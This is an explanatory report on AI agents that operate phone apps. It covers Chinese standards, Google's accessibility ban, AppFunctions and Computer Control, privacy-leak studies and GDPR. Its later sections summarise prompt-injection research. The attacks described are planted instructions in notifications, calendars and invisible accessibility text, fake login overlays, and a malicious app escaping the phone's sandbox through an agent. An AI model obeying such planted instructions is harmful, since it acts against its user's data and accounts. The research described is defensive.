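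In October 2025, the association published *Security Requirements for Action of Artificial Intelligence Agent*. Under this standard, apps shouldn't require extra authorization in a way that interferes with the user's control. Agents may operate apps through system capabilities if they inform the user and get consent. For sensitive actions, such as reading the screen, sending a message or placing an order, the agent should also show a reminder and let the user stop it. But the agent shouldn't make payments, trade shares, close accounts or unlock doors for the user at all.

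The M153 conflicted with the first standard because ZTE gave Doubao access to apps without asking their developers. The second standard would have allowed the basic design, but not payments. Neither standard settles the dispute, because association standards in China are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The financial industry has its own standard, which, according to the second Huxiu commentary, forbids agents from automatically reading or operating a financial app's screens without the institution's authorization. Banks, Ant Group, Huawei, Tencent's cloud business and ByteDance's Volcengine helped write it. ByteDance has therefore accepted that agents need authorization from banks, although under SAEP a developer's silence counts as permission for other apps.

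Competition law may also limit app makers' right to refuse agents. Zhai argued that a dominant platform that shuts out other companies' agents without good reason could be breaking rules against abusing its position or deliberately making products incompatible. Jiang cautioned that dominance is hard to prove in China. Both rules also apply only after the harm has occurred.

In May 2026, three Chinese government agencies issued general guidelines on developing AI agents, reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). On November 6, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Li's *New Access Rules for Agent Devices* (2026) describes the notice as the first to bring such devices systematically under the licensing rules for telecom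 equipment. A phone needs this license to be sold in China, so the ministry can enforce the notice in a way that a trade association can't.

Zhou (2026) reports for Xinhua, in *Strengthening Network-Access Management for Agent Devices*, that the checks on a new device under the notice will include a risk assessment. The ministry also wants closer control over how agents use permissions and carry out tasks. Before a company adds or changes an agent by updating phones already in use, experts must review its plan. Without this review, an update could give an approved phone much broader powers.

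The notice also promotes a system in which app developers declare whether they allow agents to use their apps. The system resembles SAEP but would apply to more than one company's assistant. Zhou's report doesn't mention a default for developers who make no declaration, or say whether a refusal needs a reason. ByteDance treats silence as permission, while the April 2025 standard would treat it as a refusal. The default would determine whether agents can operate the thousands of apps whose developers never respond.

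## Early 2026: Google bars autonomous agents from accessibility and builds its own route

On January 28, 2026, Google barred most phone agents in its Play Store from using accessibility services. Four weeks later it outlined two other ways for agents to use Android apps. AppFunctions lets an agent call functions that apps declare, and Computer Control lets it operate an app's screen in a separate virtual window. Only assistants with a privileged permission can use either one, and the first such assistant was Google's Gemini.

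### What the Play rule forbids

Google announced the rule in October 2025 and described it as a clarification of existing policy. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* bars developers from requesting accessibility access for "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions." Google's reasons were that such an app can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge.

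Google's developer guidance still permits fixed scripts, in which a person decides beforehand what the app will do in response to a given event. Verified accessibility tools, which carry the isAccessibilityTool label, are exempt from the ban if their autonomous features serve their main purpose of helping disabled people.

A phone agent usually starts work because its user asked it to, so a developer could argue that the user "initiates" the task and the app only plans and executes it. But this is hard to defend, because the only automation the guidance clearly allows for ordinary apps follows "a static, human-defined script," and an agent that chooses each tap after looking at the screen has no such script.

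Three kinds of app show where the line falls.

Google allows a screen reader with an AI model to look up the flight number, open the messaging app and send the number, choosing every step itself, if the screen reader's main purpose is to help blind people use their phones. Its label also lets it read the parts of a screen that a bank has marked as sensitive, though Play's general rules on user data still apply. A blind person can therefore have a more capable agent than anyone else can get from the Play Store, but that agent may also see more of their private data.

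Google doesn't allow a voice assistant for the general public to do the same errand, because it doesn't count the assistant as an accessibility tool. The assistant could presumably still offer fixed commands, such as going back a page when the user says "go back," if it shows the notice Google requires and gets the user's consent. It couldn't decide for itself which steps to take to order a pizza.

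Google allows a scripted automation app if it only follows its script. For example, someone could use Tasker to open a music app and press Play whenever they connect their headphones. If the script uses an AI model to choose which button to press, the app is planning its own actions and probably breaks the rule. A script that an AI model writes and the user approves is harder to classify. It is static once the user has saved it, but Google's guidance is unclear on whether approving a script counts as defining it.

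The rule applies only to apps in the Play Store. Google didn't change Android itself on January 28, so someone who downloads an agent from a website can still turn on its accessibility service after allowing restricted settings. The rule also doesn't cover screen recording through MediaProjection or control from a computer through adb.

### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Google added a stricter limit to Android 17, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection. This mode, introduced in Android 16, switches on many of the phone's strongest security features at once. Google designed it for people at high risk of attack.

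The accessibility limit first appeared in a test version of Android, according to Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (February 13, 2026). The site tried it with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating pop-up. With Advanced Protection on, Android grayed out dynamicSpot in the accessibility settings and displayed a message that the mode had restricted it. Android also revoked any access that users had already given to apps of this kind.

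Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported the same behavior in a public test version in March. Android 17 was released on June 16, according to Diaz's *Kids are out of school, but Android preps new parental controls* (2026). The finished version kept the limit. Its Advanced Protection feature automatically restricts accessibility services to verified accessibility tools, Pogorelec writes in *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* (2026).

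Android applies this limit wherever the app came from and whether or not it uses AI. It therefore stops agents downloaded from websites, which the Play rule does not stop, but it also stops scripted apps that the Play rule allows. Tasker, for example, loses the ability to press buttons in other apps. Some launchers, which replace the phone's home screen, also lose features, and Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* lists password managers as affected too. They should still be able to fill in forms through Android's autofill framework, but Tasker has no equally general replacement.

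At first, anyone who wanted one of these apps back had to turn off Advanced Protection entirely. Since December 1, 2026, users have been able to pause it for three hours, after which Android turns it back on (Keverenge, 2026, *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*). That is long enough to install an app from outside the Play Store, but of little use for an automation meant to run every morning.

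### AppFunctions: declared functions for agents

Google's February 2026 announcement, *The Intelligent OS*, illustrates AppFunctions with a Galaxy S26 owner who asks Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery. Gemini calls a function in Gallery and shows the photos it returns, so the user doesn't have to open Gallery or scroll through albums.

The developer begins by declaring each function in a file inside the app, with its name, the information it needs and what it returns. A software library from Google can generate this file from the app's code. One of Google's sample functions, for an email app, comes down to this:

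```
Function     searchEmails
Description  Search for emails matching a query or sender name
Needs        query (text)
Returns      a list of matching email summaries
```

When a user installs an app, Android adds the app's functions to an index. An agent searches the index, reads the descriptions and picks a function that suits the request. It can also check whether the function is currently available, because an app can turn functions off or offer some only while a particular screen is open.

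For the flight errand, the agent would call searchEmails with the airline's name, find the flight number in the results and pass it to a "send message" function in the messaging app. It would receive summaries of the matching emails and never see the rest of the inbox. The search might still return emails about a few old trips, so how much the agent sees depends on how narrowly the developer designed the function.

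Android checks each call before the app runs anything. The developer utzcoz, who analyzed Android's source code in March 2026, found that the system checks:

- that the agent is the app it claims to be
- that an employer managing the phone hasn't forbidden the call
- that the agent has permission to call functions, and access to this particular app
- that the function is switched on.

The access in the third check is specific to one agent and one app. A phone can come with some access already granted, but the user's decision overrides it. Android also records which agent called which app and when, and keeps that record for seven days. An accessibility service leaves no comparable record of what it has read.

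However, the app's developer can't tell which agent is calling. Earlier versions of Android passed along the agent's name and certificate. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, Android 17 leaves both blank, and Google wants functions to behave the same way for every caller. A messaging company can therefore refuse all agents by not declaring a "send message" function, but it can't offer the function to one agent and withhold it from another. This prevents a large app from making an exclusive deal with an assistant, but the app also has to rely on Google's judgment about which agents are trustworthy.

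Google makes that judgment through a list of approved agents, each identified by its name and certificate. An ordinary app can call only its own functions. To call another app's functions, it needs a privileged permission that, according to Google, Android gives "only to authorized system assistants." So any developer can write functions for Gemini to use, but a rival agent on the Play Store can't call them.

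Developers also need Google's approval before Gemini will use their functions. They apply to join a preview program and submit their app. Until Google publishes the connection, only testers the developer has named can use it. Adoption was still early in May 2026, when *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) reported that AppFunctions supported uses of 25 apps on phones from several makers. The messaging app KakaoTalk was privately testing functions to send messages and start voice calls.

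### Computer Control: a second screen for the agent

Most apps have no functions for an agent to call. Google's Computer Control lets an assistant operate these apps through their ordinary screens, without requiring developers to change anything.

The assistant first requests a session from Android and lists up to six apps to use one after another. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains that Android then shows the user a permission dialog. If the user agrees, Android opens the apps on a virtual display, an invisible second screen in the background, so the user can do something else on the phone. The apps have the user's real data and accounts, so the assistant doesn't have to sign in. Only one session can run at a time.

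The agent sees the virtual display through screenshots and doesn't get the accessibility tree, so it has to recognize each button by its appearance. The iOSWorld results suggest that some models do worse without the tree. But the agent doesn't need a panel on top of the app, like the one that hid most of the screen from Coati.

The agent acts through a virtual touchscreen and keyboard. The code that utzcoz examined performs a swipe in 11 small movements over about half a second, slowing toward the end. It puts text directly into the selected field, without an on-screen keyboard. After each action, the agent can wait for a signal that the screen has settled, but in that version Android simply sent the signal after a fixed time: two seconds for a tap or typed text, two and a half for a swipe, and three for opening an app. A note in the code marks these fixed delays as temporary.

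Users can follow the agent's progress in notifications or in a live view that mirrors the virtual display. They can take over at any time, and their touches on the live view then go to the app. The agent can also hand the app back to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

Android itself enforces several limits on the agent, whereas users of an accessibility service have to trust its developer to respect them. A stricter mode stops the agent from opening any app outside the session. Android always keeps its permission pop-ups out of the agent's reach, so the agent can't press "Allow" for itself. The session ends if the assistant's app stops running. However, Utzcoz found that an employer could set a policy for AppFunctions but not for Computer Control.

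The dialog offers "Always Allow" as well as a one-time choice, so the user's consent can last longer than one task. 9to5Google found the matching settings page, "Screen automation," on a Pixel 10 with a test version of Android 16. The default was to ask every time, and the only app listed was the Google app, which runs Gemini.

In the March code, Android refused to start a session while the phone was locked. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Android’s most powerful app permission* that Android 17 might let trusted apps control screen content while the phone is locked, and that Google had written a clearer warning for users. The permission system was unfinished at the time. An agent that works on a locked phone could finish a long errand in someone's pocket, but its owner would be less likely to notice a mistake.

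The three routes compare as follows:

| | Accessibility service | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that can use it | Any the user switches on, but Play bars autonomous ones that aren't accessibility tools | Authorized system assistants | Assistants the phone's maker has preloaded |
| Apps they can use | Nearly all | Those that declare functions | Those on a list from Google |
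| What the agent receives | Accessibility tree and screenshots | Whatever the function returns | Screenshots |
| When access ends | When the user switches it off | After each call, though the agent can call again | At the end of the session |

Like Doubao on the Nubia M153, an assistant using Computer Control needs a permission that no downloaded app can get. With Computer Control, though, Android rather than the assistant's own software asks the user for consent and confines the agent to the chosen apps. For app developers, the two systems differ less. Google tells developers in *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* that with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control," where the OEM is the phone's maker. Google's guide to the feature doesn't mention a way for developers to refuse, such as the one ByteDance introduced in September.

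### The phones and apps that Gemini can use

Gemini's task automation, which runs on Computer Control, began in March 2026 with six apps: Uber, Lyft, Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and Starbucks. It came first to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and then to Google's Pixel 10. The early preview was for users in the United States and South Korea.

On May 12, Google made task automation part of Gemini Intelligence, its name for a set of Gemini features built into Android. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) lists the phones that followed over the summer: the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra and Z Flip8, along with the S26 series. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that the Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27 were joining them. Task automation also reached the UK, India and Japan that month. It is still in beta and limited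 to adults.

Google hasn't published a full list of supported apps, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found a list that Google sends to Android 17 phones from its servers. On November 12, the list had 114 apps, eight more than two days earlier. Phones with an experimental version of Android received 20 more. Each entry includes the app's digital certificate, so a fake Uber app wouldn't qualify.

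Siddiqui asked Gemini to order from a nearby restaurant through Zomato, an Indian delivery app on the list. Gemini got past an unexpected screen about dark mode, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion size and put the dish in the cart along with a free dessert. It then stopped and asked him to pay. It couldn't do the same in Swiggy, a rival delivery app, because Swiggy wasn't on the list.

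Gemini couldn't yet directly operate every app on the list. Microsoft Outlook was listed, for example, but a user couldn't have Gemini open it and search for the flight number. The feature is better suited to shopping and rides. Singh (2026) tried it with groceries, food and rides in late November and found it futuristic but imperfect (*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*).

These limits make Gemini much less general than Coati, which could try to operate almost any app its user opened. They also give Google influence over competition between apps. If people start ordering dinner by asking Gemini, Zomato has an advantage over Swiggy unrelated to its food, prices or software.

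### Disabled users

Google still lets dedicated accessibility tools use AI to act autonomously, and these tools keep working under Advanced Protection. This is much better than a general ban, which would have stopped screen readers from helping with the tasks where a blind person might most want an agent, such as navigating an app with unlabeled buttons.

But many disabled people also use products made for everyone. Someone whose hands shake might prefer a popular voice assistant to a specialized one because it is cheaper, better, or the one their family knows how to set up. If that assistant comes from the Play Store, it can't plan actions through an accessibility service, even if that would help them. They can instead look for a dedicated tool with an AI agent, or buy a recent phone with Gemini Intelligence and use the apps on Google's list.

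The exemption also gives developers a reason to present a general agent as an accessibility tool, so Google has to check their declarations carefully. If it checks too strictly, it may reject unusual tools for people with cognitive or multiple disabilities, whose needs are harder to demonstrate in the short video Google asks for.

### Security, or an advantage for Gemini

Google has a good security reason to move agents away from accessibility services. Pogorelec reports that Google considers apps that abuse these services a primary route for fraud and scams. Legitimate agents are risky too, because an accessibility service gives them access to nearly the whole phone until the user switches the service off. An agent misled by a hidden instruction in an email could act in the user's banking app. With Computer Control, an agent in a session for a grocery app can't open the banking app.

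The ban also indirectly helps protect people from scams. If millions of people switched on accessibility services for popular agents, they would get used to dismissing the warning, and a scammer's request for the same permission would seem more normal.

The objection is that Google closed the route open to rivals while it was building one for Gemini. Android Authority first spotted Computer Control in October 2025, the same month that Google announced the Play rule. Since January, a company that offers a phone agent through the Play Store hasn't been able to use accessibility services for it. The company can use the new features only if a phone maker preloads its assistant and the assistant gets the necessary permissions. The timing means Google knew it would have an alternative for its own assistant, but it doesn't prove that Google wanted to hold back competitors.

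The reasons Google gave for the rule don't fully answer this objection. The same policy separately forbids apps, including agents, from using accessibility services to change settings without permission, get around privacy controls or deceive users. The new rule also bans agents that act openly, at the user's request. Google can argue that it can't reliably tell in advance which agents will break those other rules, since a model's choices depend on what it reads on the screen. That is a fair argument for caution, but it applies to Gemini as well.

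The rule also does little against criminals who avoid the Play Store, as FluBot's operators did. Advanced Protection does more because Android enforces it on the phone, but users have to turn it on. Honest developers are the most likely to obey the Play rule, so much of the burden falls on them.

Google has a stronger case for restricting Computer Control itself. Even with a separate display and a limit on apps, an agent sees whatever is in the apps it opens and may send screenshots to its developer's servers. If Google opened this access to any downloaded app, a scammer could ask for it with one convincing dialog, so some form of approval is reasonable.

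Approval need not be limited to assistants that come with the phone. Android already identifies approved agents for AppFunctions by their certificates, and utzcoz found that the list of approved agents can be updated remotely. Google already reviews Play Store apps that want accessibility access. It could also test outside agents against security requirements, admit those that pass and remove any that later misbehave. This would take work, and some bad agents might get through, but the limits built into Computer Control would reduce the damage they could do. In July 2026, the EU ordered Google to share these features with rivals.

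In the meantime, phone makers have some choice over which agent to include. Google's guide describes Computer Control as a feature for assistants that a phone's maker preloads, without limiting it to Gemini. A manufacturer could in principle build in another company's agent, as ZTE did with Doubao. But the agent's developer would have to negotiate with each manufacturer, and users who preferred that agent would have to buy a phone that included it.

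## 2026: measurements of what phone agents expose

An agent that stays within its permissions can still expose its user in two ways. It may send private data to its AI model's server during ordinary work, even when everyone involved is honest. It may also fall victim to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions on the screen that can make the agent take actions as well as reveal what it sees. Four research teams published measurements of these risks between June and September 2026.

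### What a server can learn from screenshots

PriMobiBench, from September, measures how much a company could learn about someone from their agent's screenshots. Cen and colleagues assume the snooper is at the company that runs the AI model, or is someone else with access to its logs, which may hold data for up to 30 days by default. The snooper only looks at the screenshots the agent takes while working and doesn't interfere with it.

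The researchers invented 50 users, each with 25 private attributes such as a name, occupation, health condition and income, so that they would know which answers were right. An agent carried out set tasks in 16 popular Android apps, and the researchers placed details from one user's profile where they would naturally appear, such as in a contact list or an order history. The apps displayed about two-thirds of these details, and an image generator added the rest. A typical task produced 11 screenshots with 7 to 10 private details in them. The collection has 320 recorded tasks and 2,960 details.

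Five AI models then had to list the private information in each screenshot and combine it into a profile of the user. GPT-5-mini did best at both. It found 82.5% of the details, although one passage of the paper gives 74.7%, and got 71% of the profile right when it could revise its answer several times. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 41%.

The profiles include details that no screen showed directly. A person's orders, searches and app icons can suggest what they do for a living or how much they earn. When GPT-5-mini reasoned step by step, it got 83% of the displayed attributes right and 59% of those it had to infer. It was best at names and contact details. Most models scored below 50% on habits and preferences, which were the hardest.

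Invented users may be easier to profile than real ones, because an AI model filled in most of their attributes and made them consistent, for example by matching income to occupation. But GPT-5-mini did about as well on unaltered screenshots labeled by hand, and only slightly worse on iPhone screenshots. In another test, each invented user carried out four tasks in order and changed about three habits or preferences between consecutive tasks. GPT-5-mini identified 68% of the changes, so a company that received screenshots for months could keep its profile of a user up to date, though these tests don't show that any company does.

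Users may underestimate what an agent reveals about them, even if they watch it work. Sixteen people looked through screenshots from two invented users' tasks and rated how likely each kind of information was to leak. In 32% of the cases where they thought the risk was low or weren't sure, the AI models had inferred the information correctly.

Cen and colleagues also tried blurring private parts of the screen that the task didn't require. This cut GPT-5-mini's profile accuracy from 69.5% to 47.2%, and agents chose the expected next action 6% to 10% less often. The paper's summary combines results from different versions of the method when it reports a reduction in profiling of up to 58% and a loss of about 8% in performance. The 58% reduction was for the weakest model, with blurring that ignored what the task required, and that version lowered the agents' performance by 15% to 20%.

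### How CAPED decides what to release

In June, Shen and colleagues described CAPED, a more elaborate filter they had developed. It checks each screenshot before it goes to the server and releases only what the current task needs. It can't rely on a fixed list of private items, because a message preview may be what the user wants in one task and irrelevant in the next.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send a flight number to their partner, Sam. CAPED would work through these steps:

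1. **Read the request.** A small language model lists what the task needs. Each entry has an app, a subject and a type of subject, such as "messaging app, Sam, person." CAPED then replaces the name with a placeholder, so the server receives "PERSON_1" instead of "Sam."
2. **Classify the screen.** CAPED does this mainly by checking which app is open. On a settings page, it shows everything by default. In a photo gallery or file list, it shows text but hides images. In a messaging app, it hides both.
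3. **Divide the screenshot** into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. **Check each hidden piece against the list.** The open app must be one that the task needs. If it is, CAPED reveals text that contains the subject's name or is close to it in meaning. For an image, it asks a vision model whether the subject is in the picture, or whether the image is a navigation button.
5. **Redraw the screenshot.** Sam's conversation stays visible under the name PERSON_1. Solid blocks or placeholders cover the other conversations without changing the layout, so the agent can still find its way around.

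If the agent tries to tap a covered area, CAPED can ask the user whether to reveal it for that one action. This rarely happened in the tests, and the software approved the requests automatically, so the tests don't show how well asking real users would work.

The email half of the errand is harder to protect because "my flight number" doesn't name a particular message, and CAPED has to reveal more of the app for open-ended requests like this. Such requests were a major source of the remaining leaks.

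### What the filter costs

To measure leaks, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks involving shopping, messages, health, files, photos and email. They gave a weight of 1 to facts such as shopping preferences, 2 to the content of private messages, and 3 to health, financial or legal matters. An AI judge looked at all the screenshots that left the filter during a task and marked the facts it found evidence of.

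The leakage score is the total weight of the leaked facts divided by the total weight of all the planted facts the task didn't need. For example, if the screens contained one fact of each weight and only the health fact leaked, the score would be 3/6, or 0.5. The average includes only runs in which the agent completed the task, because otherwise a filter that hid everything would get a perfect score.

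| Protection | Leakage | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.893 |
| Private text replaced, images untouched | 0.752 | 0.911 |
| CAPED without the list of task needs | 0.028 | 0.321 |
| CAPED without checks on hidden pieces | 0.124 | 0.786 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 0.929 |

Replacing names and other private text barely helped, because photos, recommendations and similar clues still revealed the facts. Without the list of task needs, CAPED leaked almost nothing, but the agent completed only 9 of the 28 tasks. The full version cut leakage by about two-thirds with no loss of performance on these tasks.

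Leakage fell less in real online services, from 0.433 to 0.347 on nine tasks in Gmail, Drive and Photos, because the item the agent needed was often surrounded by other people's messages and pictures.

CAPED also made an agent worse at ordinary phone tasks. On AndroidWorld, the agent GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 of the 116 tasks (66.4%) without the filter and 64 (55.2%) with it. Shen and colleagues examined the 19 tasks that failed only with CAPED and found that the filter had seldom covered a button the agent needed. More often, the altered screenshot led the agent to take different actions, or the agent ran out of steps. They attributed seven of the failures mainly to CAPED. The others involved problems with the apps or the test setup, or were tasks that succeeded under different conditions.

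The filter added nearly 6 seconds at the start of each task and 2.3 seconds to each step, which took 10.8 seconds in total. These times were measured on computers, so a phone might be slower.

CAPED's most serious weakness is that it treats unrecognized screens as public. If someone used a new dating app that wasn't in its rules, their messages could be sent off the phone without being covered. It also processes each screenshot without accounting for what earlier ones revealed, although PriMobiBench shows that small clues from several screens can be combined into a profile.

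### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

A privacy filter doesn't stop prompt injection, and CAPED's designers don't claim it does. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) reported how often planted text could take over two open-source agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. Both agents rely mainly on the accessibility tree but can also use screenshots.

The researchers ran the agents on physical Android phones and gave them harmless tasks, such as summarizing a shopping list or the day's events. The material the agent had to read also contained an instruction that didn't come from the user. The researchers tried putting it in nine places, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and contacts. In eight of them, the instruction was to open the phone's settings and report the build number. The build number isn't secret, but an agent that looks for it is following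 someone else's instruction instead of doing the user's task.

The table shows how often the agents did everything the planted text asked, averaged over the types of attack:

| Agent | With Gemma 4 31B | With Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use | 75% | 15% |

MobileRun faced one extra attack, a doctored guide to using a particular app, which succeeded in all 20 trials. Without that attack, MobileRun's averages would be 80% and 49%, and Qwen would still be much easier to mislead in MobileRun than in Mobile-Use. An agent's safety therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. Each combination of attack and setup had only five of the 420 trials, so small differences mean little.

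Agents sometimes carried out only part of an attack. Mobile-Use with Qwen took at least one unauthorized step in 27.5% of trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the attack. With a more harmful instruction, one step might be enough to cause damage.

One attack used text that was in the accessibility tree but not visible on the screen, so a user watching the phone would have had no warning. It succeeded in 40% to 95% of trials, depending on the agent and model. Giving screenshots to MobileRun, so that it could compare them with the tree, helped in some setups but not others. With Gemma, screenshots reduced the attack's average success rate from 89% to 62% when the agent planned before acting, but raised it from 85% to 90% when it acted directly. With Qwen, the rate fell by 7 to 12 points.

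Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest stronger defenses but haven't tested them. An agent could record which app each piece of text came from, refuse to let that text change its plan, and check with the user before opening an app unrelated to the task. Computer Control's stricter mode should stop a planted instruction from making an agent open the settings, but it wouldn't stop an instruction in an email from making the agent forward other emails if the agent was allowed to use the email app.

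### Attacks from another app on the phone

A malicious app on the same phone has more ways to deceive an agent. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven attacks of this kind on five open-source agents that run on a computer and control the phone through adb: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

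Three attacks work through the screen. In one, the malicious app covers a real app with a fake login page. Every agent typed the user's login details into the fake page in all 20 attempts. People fall for fake login pages too, but they may notice an odd detail and stop.

The other two screen attacks use text that a screenshot captures but a person can't see. Six AI models read very faint text in at least 18 of 20 attempts at every level tested. The text was a neutral sentence, so this result doesn't show that agents will obey hidden instructions, though the trials in *Not an A11y* suggest that some would.

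The remaining attacks interfere with the screenshots, typed text and commands that pass between the phone and the computer. In the worst case, the malicious app could use the agent to escape the phone's sandbox and run a program on the computer. This attack worked in every attempt against four of the five agents.

Some agents avoided particular attacks because of their design. MobA sends screenshots to the computer without first saving them on the phone, which leaves other apps little chance to alter them. AppAgent and AppAgentX enter text in a way that avoided one of the interception attacks. Open-AutoGLM encodes text before passing it on, which blocked the attack on the computer. None of these design choices helped against the attacks through the screen.

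Zhang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, further protections, including changing the contrast of screenshots to expose faint text and checking that the expected app is still open before acting. They also warn against relying on an agent to ask for confirmation before a risky action. If the model decides which actions are risky, a deceived model may classify a risky action as safe and not ask. Fixed rules, such as always asking before a payment, avoid this problem.

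These results apply to research tools connected through adb, on phones that already have a malicious app. Built-in assistants such as Gemini have different permissions and would need their own tests.

### The flight errand by three routes

The following comparison is an illustration, not a measurement. It covers the first half of the errand, in which an agent finds the flight number in the user's email. It assumes that the AI model runs on a server, no filter is in place, and the email app doesn't hide its contents with FLAG_SECURE or accessibilityDataSensitive. The function in the last column returns only the flight number.

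| What leaves the phone | Screenshots | Accessibility tree | One declared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The flight number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other emails in the inbox | Visible senders, subjects and previews | The same text, plus any in hidden elements | No |
| The rest of the confirmation | Fellow passengers, booking reference, price | The same text | No |
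| Pictures | Profile photos and images in emails | Only their descriptions | No |
| Signs of other activity | Notifications and status icons | Only if the agent reads those windows | No |

Switching from screenshots to the tree keeps faces and photos on the phone but does little to protect written messages. Using the declared function protects privacy much more, though a function that returned email summaries, as Google's sample does, would reveal more than this one.

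The email app's function also can't protect data in the second half of the errand. Unless the messaging app has its own function, the server still receives the names and latest messages of people who have nothing to do with the flight.

A narrow function would also reduce the risk of prompt injection. Anyone who knows the user's address can email instructions that an agent reading the inbox may come across. A flight number is too short to contain such instructions, though the app would have to check that what it returned was a flight number.

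### Other people's messages under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, so a friend's message is the friend's personal data even on the user's phone. The law exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the user can read the message without asking anyone. But under its introductory text, companies that provide the means for such activities aren't exempt. A company that receives an agent's screenshots on its server has to comply. If an agent ran entirely on the phone and sent its developer nothing, the developer would have far fewer obligations.

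Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for using each person's data. The user can consent to the use of their own data but not a friend's, because consent must come from the person the data is about. The company's contract with the user doesn't cover the friend either. The most plausible remaining basis is "legitimate interests," for which the company would have to show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the friend's rights and interests don't outweigh that interest.

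European regulators have considered a similar problem in banking. A budgeting app that reads a customer's account also has access to information about who has paid the customer and what for. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, called these people "silent parties" in guidelines from 2020. It accepted that the app's provider could rely on legitimate interests to process their data for the service the customer had requested, within the limits of what those people would reasonably expect. The provider couldn't use the data for a different purpose unless a law allowed it. The Board also considered it unworkable to ask silent parties for consent, because the provider would have to process their data to ask.

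In the flight errand, this reasoning could allow a company to process a message preview that appeared while the agent was opening the partner's conversation. Using that preview to train a model or build a profile of the friend would be much harder to justify. Regulators took a similar position in 2017 on people who move their emails and contacts to a new provider. The provider may handle other people's data for the user's purposes but not for its own.

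Even with a legal basis, the company must follow the GDPR's data minimization principle, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. If the email app offers a function that returns the flight number, the company will struggle to explain why it needed to see the inbox. If there is no such function, the company can argue that it had to read the screen, but not necessarily that it had to send the whole screen to a server.

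The Board recommended digital filters for budgeting apps to leave out information the service doesn't need. CAPED is such a filter. The GDPR lets companies consider cost and the state of the art when they choose safeguards, so a company might object that CAPED would make its agent fail too often, but this objection will weaken as filters improve.

The hardest cases involve sensitive data. A message preview may reveal a friend's illness, religion or political opinions. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the friend's explicit consent, and a legitimate interest isn't enough. The Board told payment companies without an exception to use technical measures to keep sensitive data out. An agent has to read a screen to detect such data, so the check would have to happen on the phone, before anything goes to a server. CAPED attempts this, but it let through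 health information in photo and email apps, which shows how hard it is to do reliably. Regulators may not treat phone agents exactly like budgeting apps, but a company that sends unfiltered screenshots of people's inboxes to a server would be taking a considerable legal risk.

### Signal's objection

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people in a conversation can read it. But their phones have to decrypt the messages to display them, so an agent that reads the screen gets the decrypted text. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind Signal, argues that this defeats the purpose of encryption. Bloomberg's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (January 2026) quoted her warning that an agent with "root access permissions" could be hijacked. Root access means complete control of the operating system,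 which is more than either an accessibility service or Computer Control gives an agent. But the attack studies support her broader concern, because the agents hijacked in them didn't have root access.

Whittaker (2026) announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* on November 20 that Signal would restrict the agents built into phones. On iOS 27, the app now blocks screenshots by default. On Android, it blocks them when it detects an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. Users can turn the protection off. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as "a useful new barrier."

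Whittaker acknowledges that the barrier is incomplete, because agents might still get messages from files on the device. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) points out that someone's messages may also be exposed through the phone or computer of anyone else in the conversation.

Her main complaint is that Signal can no longer guarantee privacy by itself. Outside experts can inspect Signal's code, but once an agent has captured a message, Signal doesn't control where it goes or how long anyone keeps it. She says Google and Apple have documented their agents so poorly that Signal's developers had to spend months investigating what the agents do. She wants developers to have a simple way to keep agents away from their apps' screens, files and notifications without making the apps worse to use. She also objects to outside agents that use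 accessibility settings as a "skeleton key."

The best reply to Whittaker is that encryption never hid messages from the recipient's own phone, or from tools the recipient chose to use. A blind person's screen reader, for example, also has to read decrypted messages. On this view, the privacy risk depends on how much an agent sees and where the data goes, and designers can limit both with app restrictions, filters such as CAPED, and narrow functions. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, which responds to EU decisions rather than to Whittaker, adds that phone makers already vet the assistants that get powerful access to Android.

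Companies can also process data on servers designed so that the company can't read it. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, now runs a chatbot called Confer. According to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), only the user can read its conversations. Whittaker doesn't consider such techniques a complete solution, because the operating system's owner would still decide how much privacy to guarantee.

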